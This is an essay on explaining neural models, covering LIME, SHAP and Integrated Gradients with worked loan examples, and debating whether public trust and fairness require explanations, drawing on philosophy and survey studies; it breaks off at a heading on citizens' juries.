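# Explanations of neural models as a condition of public trust and fairness

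## Neural models, explanations and relevance scores

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field of research that tries to describe, in terms people understand, why a computer model produced a particular output. Its hardest cases are neural models. A neural model consists of many layers of numerical weights, which are set by a training program rather than a programmer. The program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Companies and public bodies use such models, along with simpler ones, to help decide who gets credit or a job and whom the police stop. Many researchers and lawmakers hold that this use calls for explanations, because without them the public could neither trust the models nor know that they are fair.

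A bank might train a neural model on its past loans. An applicant enters their income, debts, address and a few dozen other facts (each called a feature), and the model turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The score is low, so the bank declines the application, and the applicant asks why.

If the bank used a linear model, it could find an answer in the model itself, because such a model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. If the formula is 0.2, plus 0.01 for every £1,000 of income, minus 0.02 for every £1,000 of debt, an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £20,000 scores 0.1, and the debt lowered the score by 0.4. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) explain in their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, that the sign of a coefficient gives the direction of a feature's influence and its size gives the strength. They add that this reading becomes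 unreliable when features are correlated, as income and savings tend to be.

A neural model spreads the effect of debt across many weights instead of giving it a single coefficient. The first layer multiplies the debt figure by many different weights, adds each product to weighted amounts of the other features, and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function. The results become the inputs of the next layer, and so on through the remaining layers. The effect of any one weight on the final score therefore depends on many of the others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020) attributes both the strength and the opacity of these models to their depth, since stacked layers can detect patterns at several levels of abstraction, but how to put a long chain of non-linear functions into words is an open problem. A single weight also has no fixed meaning. Training can end at either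 of two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, and which set it reaches may depend only on the random starting weights.

The bank could print out every weight and multiplication behind the declined application, so secrecy is not the problem, but the applicant would still not have a reason for the decision. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (Leslie, 2019), a guide for the British public sector, calls such a model a "mathematical glass box" because even a network with a hundred million parameters is a closed series of computable steps, and so is fully transparent as mathematics.

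### Three things that people call an explanation

The applicant's "why?" is ambiguous. The applicant may be asking how the whole system works, including which features the model uses and how its scores generally vary with them. The question could instead be about what in this particular application lowered the score. Or the applicant may want a justification, meaning reasons to think the bank was right to decline.

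An explanation of a prediction can be accurate without justifying it. If a bank truthfully reports that an applicant's postcode lowered their score, it may also give the applicant grounds for a complaint. Leslie therefore separates explanation from justification. A public body should first explain in plain language how and why the model produced its result, in terms of everyday social life rather than the model's mathematics. It must do this before it can test the explanation against standards of ethical permissibility, non-discrimination and safety. Leslie also asks the body to justify the process by which it designed and introduced the system, which requires records and audits but no insight into any single output.

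Most explanation methods replace the complicated model with a simple approximation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare these approximations to scientific models such as Newtonian physics, which works well for engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A global approximation covers every possible input, while a local one covers only inputs close to a single case. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that someone who does not know the limits of a local approximation will be misled. A good local explanation of one declined loan is therefore no evidence that the model as a whole is acceptable.

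They also note that different people have different questions. The builders of a system want to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. The decision subject, the person the decision is about, is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time.

### How relevance scores work

The most common explanation of a single prediction is a list of relevance scores, which are numbers that represent how much each input feature contributed to that prediction. Researchers also call these scores feature attributions or feature importances. For the declined applicant, the list might be debt −0.3, income −0.2 and years at current address +0.05.

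Saying that a feature contributed to a model's output requires a point of comparison. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they tacitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. Many methods measure each feature's contribution against a baseline, which is a reference input or set of inputs. For photographs, the baseline is often an all-black image. For loan applications, it could be a typical applicant or the average over all past applicants, and the choice changes the scores.

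Three methods dominate the discussion, and they arrive at their numbers by quite different routes.

#### LIME: a straight line fitted nearby

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the method only needs to run the model and read the output, without access to the weights.

LIME can explain why a model that sorts messages from an internet discussion group into "Christianity" and "Atheism" put a particular message under "Atheism". It first splits the message into parts that a person can recognise, in this case words. It then makes thousands of copies, each with some words deleted at random, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy that lacks two words counts for much more than one that lacks fifty. Finally, it fits a linear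 model, limited to perhaps ten words, to the weighted results. The coefficients of this linear model are the relevance scores.

LIME looks for the simple model that minimises the weighted squared error between its outputs and the original model's, plus a penalty for complexity. The simple model needs to fit well only near the case being explained, a property that Ribeiro and colleagues call local fidelity. They concede that if the original model is highly non-linear even there, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully.

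An example in the paper that introduced LIME shows why the method caught on. A non-neural classifier sorted 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME's scores showed what the accuracy figure did not, that the words driving its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" group.

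#### Shapley values and SHAP: averaging over coalitions

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it. When the Shapley value is applied to a model, the players are the features, and the gain is the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its output at the baseline.

A model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the applicant whose score needs explaining has high income and low debt, and the baseline is an applicant with low income and high debt.

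| Income | Debt | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| low | high | 0 (baseline) |
| high | high | 0.5 |
| low | low | 0 |
| high | low | 1 |

To compute the Shapley values, we switch the features from their baseline values to the applicant's, one at a time. If we switch income first, the score rises from 0 to 0.5, so income adds 0.5. Switching debt then raises it from 0.5 to 1, so debt also adds 0.5. If we switch debt first, the score stays at 0, so debt adds nothing. Switching income then raises it from 0 to 1, so income adds 1. There is no reason to prefer either order, so each feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds in the two orders. This is (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75 for income and (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25 for debt. The two values add up to 1, which is the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline's.

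The calculation for a declined applicant with low income and high debt is the same in reverse. With the strong applicant as the baseline, income receives a relevance score of −0.75 and debt receives −0.25.

With more features there are more orders, and the general formula collects them into groups. Write M for the number of features, S for any set of features that leaves out feature i, and v(S) for the model's output when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The score of feature i is then

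φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every possible S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan example M is 2 and both fractions equal one half, which gives back the plain average.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) turned this into a method called SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Few models can run with a feature left blank, so SHAP defines v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, with the unknown ones varying as they do in the data. When no features are known, this is the model's average output, which Lundberg and Lee call the base value. Adding the relevance scores to the base value one by one gives the output for the case at hand.

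The number of sets S doubles with each added feature. Thirty features give more than half a billion sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores, often by assuming that the features are independent. One of its estimation methods fits a weighted linear model, much as LIME does, but with weights that follow from a theorem rather than from judgement.

Much of SHAP's appeal comes from Lundberg and Lee's theorem about methods that explain an output as a base value plus one score per feature. They showed that only the Shapley value satisfies three properties: the scores and base value add up to the model's output; an absent feature receives a score of zero; and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more, or just as much, whatever the other features are. LIME with its usual settings does not satisfy all three.

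#### Integrated Gradients: adding up slopes

A gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes as one feature changes by a tiny amount. Gradients are easy to obtain for neural models because the software that trains them already computes them. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-feature model to show how the gradient at the applicant's own values, a natural choice of relevance score, can fail. The model's output equals x as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. Between a baseline of x = 0 and an input of x = 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and x must be responsible for the whole rise because it is the only feature. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is zero and x would get no credit.

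Integrated Gradients, their remedy, averages the gradient at many points along a straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the change in the feature. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. The change in x is 2, so x receives a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the full rise in the output. With several features, each is scored the same way, and the scores always add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Between 20 and 300 runs of the model are enough.

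SHAP's scores also add up, but the two methods can divide the same total differently. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because that number is always the smaller along the straight line from baseline to input and so always sets the output. The Shapley value gives each number half the credit, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Their paper argued that the straight line is the only path that treats features symmetrically, but other mathematicians later found counterexamples to its claims of uniqueness. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) has since given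 sets of conditions under which Integrated Gradients is the only possible method.

A relevance score of 0.25 means different things under LIME and SHAP. LIME describes how the model behaves close to the case being explained. SHAP and Integrated Gradients take the difference in the model's output between the case and a baseline that may be far from it, and divide that difference among the features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these shares can be a poor guide to what the model would do if a feature changed.

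### Terms for judging explanations and decisions

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on the distinction because researchers often blur it. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be worse than none. They argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right does not test its faithfulness, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model.

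A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "with £4,000 less debt, you would have got the loan." A relevance score does not show whether changing an input would change the decision. In the worked example, the declined applicant's debt has a score of −0.25, yet clearing the debt and changing nothing else would leave the model's output at 0.

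A protected attribute is a trait, such as sex or race, on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. A bank that deletes the protected attribute from its forms may still have a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about the attribute, as a postcode can about race. Demographic parity is one possible test of the results. It requires that groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, so a bank that lends to 60% of the men who apply must also lend to 60% of the women who apply.

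Model multiplicity occurs when many equally accurate models differ in their predictions or explanations. The two-feature model has a counterpart that outputs 0.5 for low debt alone and 0 for high income alone. If the bank's records contain only applicants who are strong on both features or weak on both, the two models fit the records equally well. But in the counterpart, debt receives a relevance score of 0.75 and income 0.25.

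### Who argues that trust and fairness need explanations

The papers that introduced these methods already argued for them on the grounds of trust. Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the concern that people will not use a model or prediction they do not trust. They distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to deploy it, and argue that both depend on how well people understand the model's behaviour. Their typical user is a professional, such as a doctor who sees which symptoms led a model to predict flu and uses medical knowledge to accept or reject the prediction. A year later, Lundberg and Lee list "appropriate user trust" as the first benefit of interpreting a model correctly. Neither paper says much about the people affected by predictions, such as patients or loan applicants.

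Leslie's guide applied the argument to government and extended it to fairness. Leslie writes that understanding the logic and technical workings of these systems "is a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". He reasons that discrimination may lie deep in the way a model combines features, and that a team that cannot draw humanly understandable factors out of the model may be unable to tell how or why it goes wrong. According to The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024), the institute expanded the guide between 2021 and 2023 into a series of eight workbooks for the public sector.

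Camburu argues that for neural systems to win widespread public trust, and to ensure that they are fair, "we must have human-intelligible explanations" of their decisions. She supports this with examples of accurate models that rely on bad reasons. In one set of hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, so a model trained on those records could learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, when it actually raises it. These patients had survived more often because doctors knew of the added risk and treated them sooner and more attentively. Camburu also cites doubts about the fairness of COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, and notes that the law in some countries already requires explanations. By the time of Mumuni and Mumuni's survey, the idea had become routine, and the survey lists trust and fairness among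 the benefits of explanation with a sentence or two on each.

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. Its inquiry had received more than 70 written submissions, and the committee had invited Leslie, among other experts, to speak. The report describes AI systems as a "black box" because the reasons for their results are unclear, and lists this opacity among the factors that make harm more likely. It considers the danger greatest for groups that are already disadvantaged. Its summary argues from rights rather than trust, naming equality, privacy and the right to an effective remedy as those at stake.

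The committee's recommendation is more modest than the diagnosis might suggest. It would require organisations whose systems significantly affect people to disclose that they use AI and to give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for" (report quoted in Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). A bank could meet this duty by announcing that it uses AI to assess loan applications, without telling a declined applicant what lowered their score.

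Two arguments recur in these documents, often mixed together. The trust argument is that people can trust a system only if they understand why it makes its decisions, and nobody can understand a neural model without explanations in human terms, so the public cannot trust neural models that come without them. The fairness argument is that institutions owe people decisions made on fair grounds, but nobody can check or show the grounds of a neural model's output without an explanation people understand, so using such a model fairly requires one.

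## Trust and the claim that it requires understanding

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) point out in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers who recommend explanations to build trust seldom define it. Whether trust requires understanding depends a good deal on the definition.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Relying on something means acting on the expectation that it will perform as it should. People who rely on a car to start in the morning are annoyed if it fails, but it would be odd for them to feel betrayed, whereas a friend who reveals a secret can betray them. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature by Durán and Pozzi (2025), therefore describes trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which philosophers variously take to be goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Models have no goodwill, so some philosophers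 conclude that people can rely on models but never trust them. Jacovi and colleagues still use the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems, but their definition does not assume that the systems have any.

On that definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it can keep to a particular "contract" and accept the risk that it will not. A contract is any behaviour the person expects, such as predicting repayment correctly or treating racial groups alike. A loan officer who uses a credit model risks lending to someone who defaults, and an applicant risks losing a loan they deserve. The question of trust arises only when someone has something to lose. Trust is specific to the contract, so the loan officer might trust the model to rank applicants by risk but distrust its treatment of women.

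Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of whatever receives the trust. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the difference with Zholia Alemi, whose patients very likely trusted her even though she practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification.

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. They imagine a company that pays for both a good model and a polished screen to display its predictions. If users trust the model because of the screen, their trust is unwarranted even though the model is good, because it would stay the same if the model got worse. Researchers could test for this by measuring people's trust, secretly damaging the model, and measuring trust again. The more the trust falls, the more of it was warranted.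 By the same reasoning, distrust of a bad model is a good outcome.

In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a lecture given after the banking crisis, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2009) said that trust benefits the people who place it only if they place it well, although misplaced trust can be valuable to those who want to dupe them. The aim should be to help people trust the trustworthy and refuse to trust the rest, which requires evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. Polls of what the public trusts do not provide this evidence, because respondents may have judged badly. By O'Neill's standard, an explanation that made applicants trust a bank's model regardless of the model's quality would be harmful.

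### One user's trust and the public's

The definition from Jacovi and colleagues fits a loan officer well, because the officer sees hundreds of predictions, learns which kinds turn out badly, and may be able to overrule the model. Most of the public never sees the model, and many of the people it affects did not choose to deal with it. People in this position can mainly trust or distrust the institution that uses the model. They trust the bank to have tested it, to notice when it goes wrong and to correct mistakes.

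Jacovi and colleagues deliberately set aside cases where someone trusts a model because they trust its developers. They count this as trust between people, to which their definition of warrant does not apply. But institutions fit the older philosophical account of trust better than models do. A bank has duties and makes commitments, so its customers can sensibly feel betrayed if it breaks them, and Durán and Pozzi expect little difficulty in extending the idea of trust from individuals to bodies such as the World Health Organization. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, concludes that effort should go into making the social and technical setting around an AI system trustworthy, not just the system itself.

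People can trust an institution without trusting every prediction it uses, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a careful hospital runs a well-tested model that misreads one patient's scan. The patient could reasonably go on trusting the hospital. Now suppose a town council buys an untested model that happens to be right about one household. If the household learned how the council chose the model, it would have reason to stop trusting the council, even though the prediction was correct.

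### The argument step by step

The slogan that people cannot trust what they do not understand conflates a prediction about how people will react with a claim about what they ought to trust. Surveys and experiments can check the prediction, but the claim needs an argument.

1. The public should trust a model only if it has grounds for thinking the model trustworthy.
2. To have such grounds, someone must know why the model predicts as it does.
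3. Only an explanation that the public can understand gives it that knowledge.

It would follow that the public should not trust a neural model that comes without such an explanation.

Few people would deny that trust needs grounds, a view O'Neill defends for much of her lecture. She adds that in a complex society these grounds are usually indirect. A shopper who knows little about computers can still buy one sensibly by checking the specification, brand and guarantee. People disagree about whether grounds for trusting a model must include knowing why it makes its predictions, and whether the public needs that knowledge first-hand.

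### Is trust more than confidence in accuracy?

Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, asks whether trust is "simply confidence that a model will perform well". If it is, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy, and an explanation would add nothing.

Lipton then describes kinds of trust that an accuracy figure cannot justify. A police force might trust a model to forecast recorded crime accurately, but not to account for racial bias in the records or the effect of sending more officers to the same streets. Someone considering handing decisions over to a model needs to know which cases it gets right as well as how many.

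Suppose a loan officer decides 1,000 applications and gets 100 of them wrong. Two models each get 80 wrong, so both are 92% accurate. The first model's errors all fall among the 100 applications that the officer also got wrong, so replacing the officer with this model would introduce no new mistakes. The second model's errors all fall on applications that the officer got right. Replacing the officer with this model would fix 100 mistakes but introduce 80 new ones, so the bank would have good reason to keep the officer involved.

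Trust in a model is therefore more than confidence in its overall accuracy. But the bank could tell these two models apart without learning why either decides as it does, by comparing their decisions with the officer's on old cases whose outcomes it knows. To show what explanations add, Jacovi and colleagues describe a credit model that does no better than a coin toss overall but is more often right about certain groups of applicants. An explanation might reveal this, but so might a table of test results for each group.

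### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often have excellent grounds for using a treatment that nobody can explain. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023), a reply to London, repeats the two main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, though it is still uncertain why it works. Their grounds for using such drugs are that patients who take them do better than similar patients who do not.

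London also thinks that a convincing account of the mechanism can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because a theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would prevent its return, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London calls it "a lethal prejudice" to prefer a simpler model to a more accurate one without evidence of some compensating benefit to patients. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of opaque models, but it treats London's comparison as the best objection to its thesis.

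Medicines show that people can have grounds to trust something they don't understand, but the usual test of a neural model is weaker evidence than a drug trial. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not others, and compare what happens to them. The usual test of a model only compares its predictions with existing records. A pneumonia model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk could pass such a test and still be a dangerous guide to whom a hospital should treat first.

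London answers that the model was right about what it had learned to predict, which was who dies under the usual standard of care, and that the error would be using it for something else. To avoid that error, a hospital has to know how its records came about and test the model on the decision it will inform. Neither task involves interpreting the weights. This seems correct, but it is much easier to think of the right test once somebody has seen that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

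### Reliable processes in place of understanding

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn the point about medicines into a general theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor has good reason to believe a model's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The doctor need not know how it arrives at a dose, but does need evidence of its reliability, and Durán and Jongsma describe four kinds:

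- **Verification and validation.** Developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- **Robustness analysis.** Researchers check whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact, for example of a poor simplifying assumption.
- **Track record.** The methods and practices behind the system have a history of successes and failures in earlier use.
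- **Expert knowledge.** Specialists in the field evaluate the system and its results.

Later evidence can overturn reasons of this sort. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, a 2026 paper that builds on the theory, describes them as "defeasible".

Durán and Jongsma also object that an explanation method is itself an algorithm, so trust in it needs to be justified too. A doctor who looks at a heatmap laid over a photograph of a mole needs grounds for believing that it correctly represents what the model did. If those grounds are tests of the explanation method, the doctor's trust ultimately rests on tests rather than on explanation. If they are a further explanation, the doctor needs grounds for believing that one as well.

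Knowing how an algorithm works may not be enough for trust either. In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán considers an algorithm that classifies suspects as criminals or non-criminals. People who equate justification with access to the algorithm's inner workings would have to accept its classifications once they had that access, even if the evidence about its reliability gave them strong reason to reject them.

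The case against transparency is less clear-cut than it sounds. Durán and Jongsma propose adding transparency to their list of evidence, though they leave the details for another occasion. At one point they call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it. They also accept that a system's reliability depends on where it is used. IBM's cancer adviser, Watson for Oncology, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

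A justified belief also does not settle what to do. If a model estimates that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, two doctors can both say that they are putting safety first and still act differently. One may give antibiotics immediately, while the other waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

Philosophers disagree about whether reliability is enough for trust. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that some kinds of trust plausibly require explainability, but that people should not have those kinds of trust in AI. Ning Fan replied that opaque systems are not fit objects of trust at all. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, largely agrees with Baron, who holds that people can appropriately trust a system they cannot explain if they have a sound inductive basis, such as a good record of past performance.

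### Where a good test record falls short

Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque models could bring large benefits to medicine, but deny that hospitals should choose a model on accuracy alone, because a model helps patients only if doctors interpret its output well and act on it. Some pathologists in a study they cite wanted a system only to point out suspicious regions of an image, and did not need it to be very accurate, since they would examine those regions themselves. Other research has found that experts tend to reject advice even from algorithms with good records, and do so more often when the system seems opaque. Hatherley and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who thinks that simple models can often match neural ones, in which case choosing a model that doctors can understand would not reduce accuracy.

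These are good reasons for a hospital to care about interpretability, but they mostly concern whether patients benefit. The hospital could run a trial in which some doctors use an opaque model and others use a simpler one, and compare their patients' outcomes. If patients did better with the opaque model, doctors would have grounds for using it without knowing why it makes its predictions.

Hatherley and colleagues defend models that doctors can follow directly. They doubt that relevance scores and similar after-the-fact explanations make up for a model's opacity, because such explanations only approximate the model and add a new layer of uncertainty. Seeing which part of a scan most influenced a cancer prediction gives a physician who disagrees with it little reason to change their mind. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, counters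 that even an approximation can improve a doctor's working knowledge of a system and make the doctor and system more accurate together. Experiments are needed to test whether it does.

A test record may not carry over to new conditions, which threatens reliability as a ground for trust more directly. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a test can justify trust only if the labels are correct, the cases are representative, conditions do not drift much between the test and later use, and the measure of success matches what people are trusting the model to do. Each of these requirements can fail without any change in the model.

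Credit scoring is a good example because borrowers respond to it. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio, a feature used in credit scores, by asking for higher credit limits while spending as much as before. Their scores rise although they are no better able to repay. The more people do this, the less reliably the old test results indicate the model's accuracy on current applicants. In the pneumonia case, using the model to decide who got urgent care could itself cause such a change, because patients with asthma might lose the treatment that had made their risk low.

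Someone who knows what a model depends on may be able to foresee such failures. Without relevance scores, users of the message classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues examined might have discovered its dependence on header words only after applying it to messages with different headers. Monitoring a model in use also catches failures, but only after they have harmed people, and it can never catch some of them. For example, a bank that tracks whether its borrowers repay does not learn whether the people it declined would have repaid.

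A person can have grounds for trusting a model without knowing why it predicts as it does, but knowing why can also be a ground for trust. This knowledge matters most where conditions are likely to change and where nobody can observe the results of many decisions. Ferrario and Loi (2022) reach a compatible view by defining trust as reliance without monitoring. On their account, an explanation fosters trust only if it justifies the belief that a system is trustworthy, so that its users can monitor it less. A loan officer who has to study the relevance scores for every application is still monitoring the model.

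### Trust through inspectors

Airline passengers do not know why a wing holds under load, and few could follow the engineering if it were explained to them. They rely on inspectors to know what to look for and to ground an aircraft that fails. If inspectors can do something similar for neural models, the public does not need to understand them.

Jacovi and colleagues call this trust "by proxy", and list it as one way people can gain warranted trust in a model without following its reasoning. They add that an intelligible explanation may be useless to someone without the relevant expertise. To judge a model by its reasoning, a person must understand the reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning would look like. Most loan applicants have views on whether a bank should use their postcode, but few patients have any idea which features of a tissue sample should count towards a diagnosis.

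Experts may also be unable to explain everything they know. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge for a path from what one party knows to what the other knows. In this model, explanation can fail even if both sides have complete knowledge, communicate perfectly and want the same thing, and a more knowledgeable explainer may find it harder to explain an insight. If that is right, people need trust when explanation fails, and it makes little sense to require a full explanation before trusting.

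Relying on inspectors raises the question of why anyone should trust them. O'Neill treats auditing as a source of indirect evidence for people who cannot judge an institution's work directly, and insists that these people must be able to use it. Many systems of accountability don't provide such evidence. Patients sign consent forms they cannot understand, which protects the hospital from liability but gives the patients no reason to trust it. School league tables are easy to understand, but they rest on the assumption that an exam mark means the same in every subject. O'Neill therefore rejects a division into "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters".

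If the public relies on inspectors to vouch for a model, people don't need to understand the model's computations, but they do need to be able to judge who inspected it, who paid the inspectors, whether they have caught bad models before, and what happens when they do. Some doubts about the model will still remain. In *"I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms at face value"*, an interview study on machine-learning tools for diagnosing rare diseases, participants said that trust in the people who develop and use such a tool is important, but that trust must also be based on the tool's own performance.

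#### What the inspectors have to understand

An aircraft inspector does not need to know how to design a wing, but the inspection rules are based on other people's knowledge of how wings fail. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a given neural model fails. The banking crisis is a warning about chains of experts in which nobody at the end understands the product. O'Neill recalls that banks sold packages of risky assets that many others could not understand, and that eventually people inside the banking system could not understand them either.

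The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks a gap of this kind rules out well-founded trust in science that depends on opaque AI. Koskinen argues that scientists have to trust one another's results, and that nobody can properly take responsibility for how a system works if nobody understands it. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, agrees that science depends on trust between people, but denies that full transparency is necessary for it.

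Peters has the stronger argument if inspectors can do their work with less than full transparency. Much of what they need is information from outside the model, such as where the training data came from, how the people in the data differ from the people the model will affect, and how the model has performed elsewhere. They also need some idea of what the model depends on so that they can decide what to test. An inspector who does not suspect that a classifier relies on message headers has no particular reason to try it on messages without them.

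An inspector can use an explanation to form suspicions about a model, then test each one with an experiment on the model. This partly answers Durán and Jongsma's objection that explanation methods are themselves opaque, because the inspector does not have to trust the explanation. It also fits the view of Mittelstadt and colleagues that simplified approximations of a model can be extremely useful to experts who know where the approximations are inaccurate. An explanation that hides a real dependence would still do damage, because the inspector would not think to test for it.

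### The form of the argument that survives

The claim that the public should never trust a neural model without an explanation it can understand is too strong. A narrower claim about institutions is much easier to defend. A bank or public body that wants people to trust its use of a neural model should have competent people test the model on the decision it will inform, under the conditions in which it will be used. The testers should know enough about what the model depends on to say when their results would no longer apply. The institution should also give the public evidence that ordinary people can assess, showing that the testers are honest and competent and that the institution acts on their findings.

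How much people need to understand a model before they can trust it depends on its use. An electricity company that forecasts the next day's demand finds out every day how wrong it was, and after a few years the record of errors is nearly all the evidence anyone needs. Lenders and parole boards wait years for results and get them only for the people they approved. Testers therefore have much less evidence of how well these models perform, and must rely more on knowing what the models' predictions depend on.

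Even an institution that meets all these conditions gives people grounds for trusting its practice rather than any single decision. If a bank's model is wrong about one applicant in twenty, a declined applicant who knows that the testers did their job well still cannot tell whether the model was wrong about them.

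## What the public says it wants

Polls can show whether people object to a model that nobody has explained to them, and whether they still object if explaining it would require making it less accurate.

### Explanations at no cost

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 Americans each read short descriptions of 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". "Explainable" meant that the AI's decision could be explained in non-technical terms.

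The median rating was 4, with a 5 for reviewing parole cases and a 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that took the decision itself and AI that only advised a person. In two follow-up studies, with 258 Americans and 246 Britons chosen to match their national populations, the average ratings were 3.70 and 3.68. People in both countries rated explanations about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, and about 0.6 points higher when the AI was allocating something scarce.

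Most uses that involved scarcity also had high stakes, so Nussberger and colleagues ran an experiment with 84 people to separate the two. It covered five uses of AI: allocating vaccines, prioritising first responders in a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and assigning flight seats to standby passengers. In the vaccine case, the flu was either mild or deadly, and the vaccine was either plentiful or very limited. High stakes raised the ratings by 0.85 points and scarcity raised them by 0.49. In another study, 261 people rated explanations as slightly less important for more accurate models, but the average stayed at 3.72 or above even for a model that was right 90% of the time.

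People evidently like the idea of explanations, especially for decisions such as parole and hiring. But these ratings cost them nothing.

### Explanations at the cost of accuracy

In the last two studies, participants had to trade accuracy against explainability. They moved a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". Nussberger and colleagues scored the midpoint as 0 and preferences for accuracy as negative. The average was −0.36 in a study of 112 Americans (95% confidence interval −0.41 to −0.30) and −0.32 in a study of 1,344 people who matched the US population in age, gender and race (−0.36 to −0.29).

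High stakes moved the average a further 0.42 towards accuracy in the smaller study and 0.28 in the larger one. Scarcity moved it by 0.30 and 0.15. People were therefore most willing to give up explanations in the situations where they had rated them most important. These preferences can be consistent: if a wrong decision could kill someone, both a reason and a right answer become more valuable, but the value of a right answer may rise more. But Nussberger and colleagues call the effects of stakes and scarcity in the larger study "extremely small", and the effect of scarcity was no longer significant in a further experiment that did not mention that stakes and scarcity could vary.

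People preferred accuracy overall in both studies, but only modestly. Judging by the test statistics, both averages lay about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint. The slider may also have tilted people towards accuracy, because an accurate AI is useful even if nobody can explain it, while an AI that is never right is useless however well anyone can explain it. Nussberger and colleagues add that they may have inflated accuracy's appeal by defining it as making fewer "mistakes". Because the slider had no units, the answers do not show how many extra errors people would accept in return for an explanation.

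### Two citizens' juries

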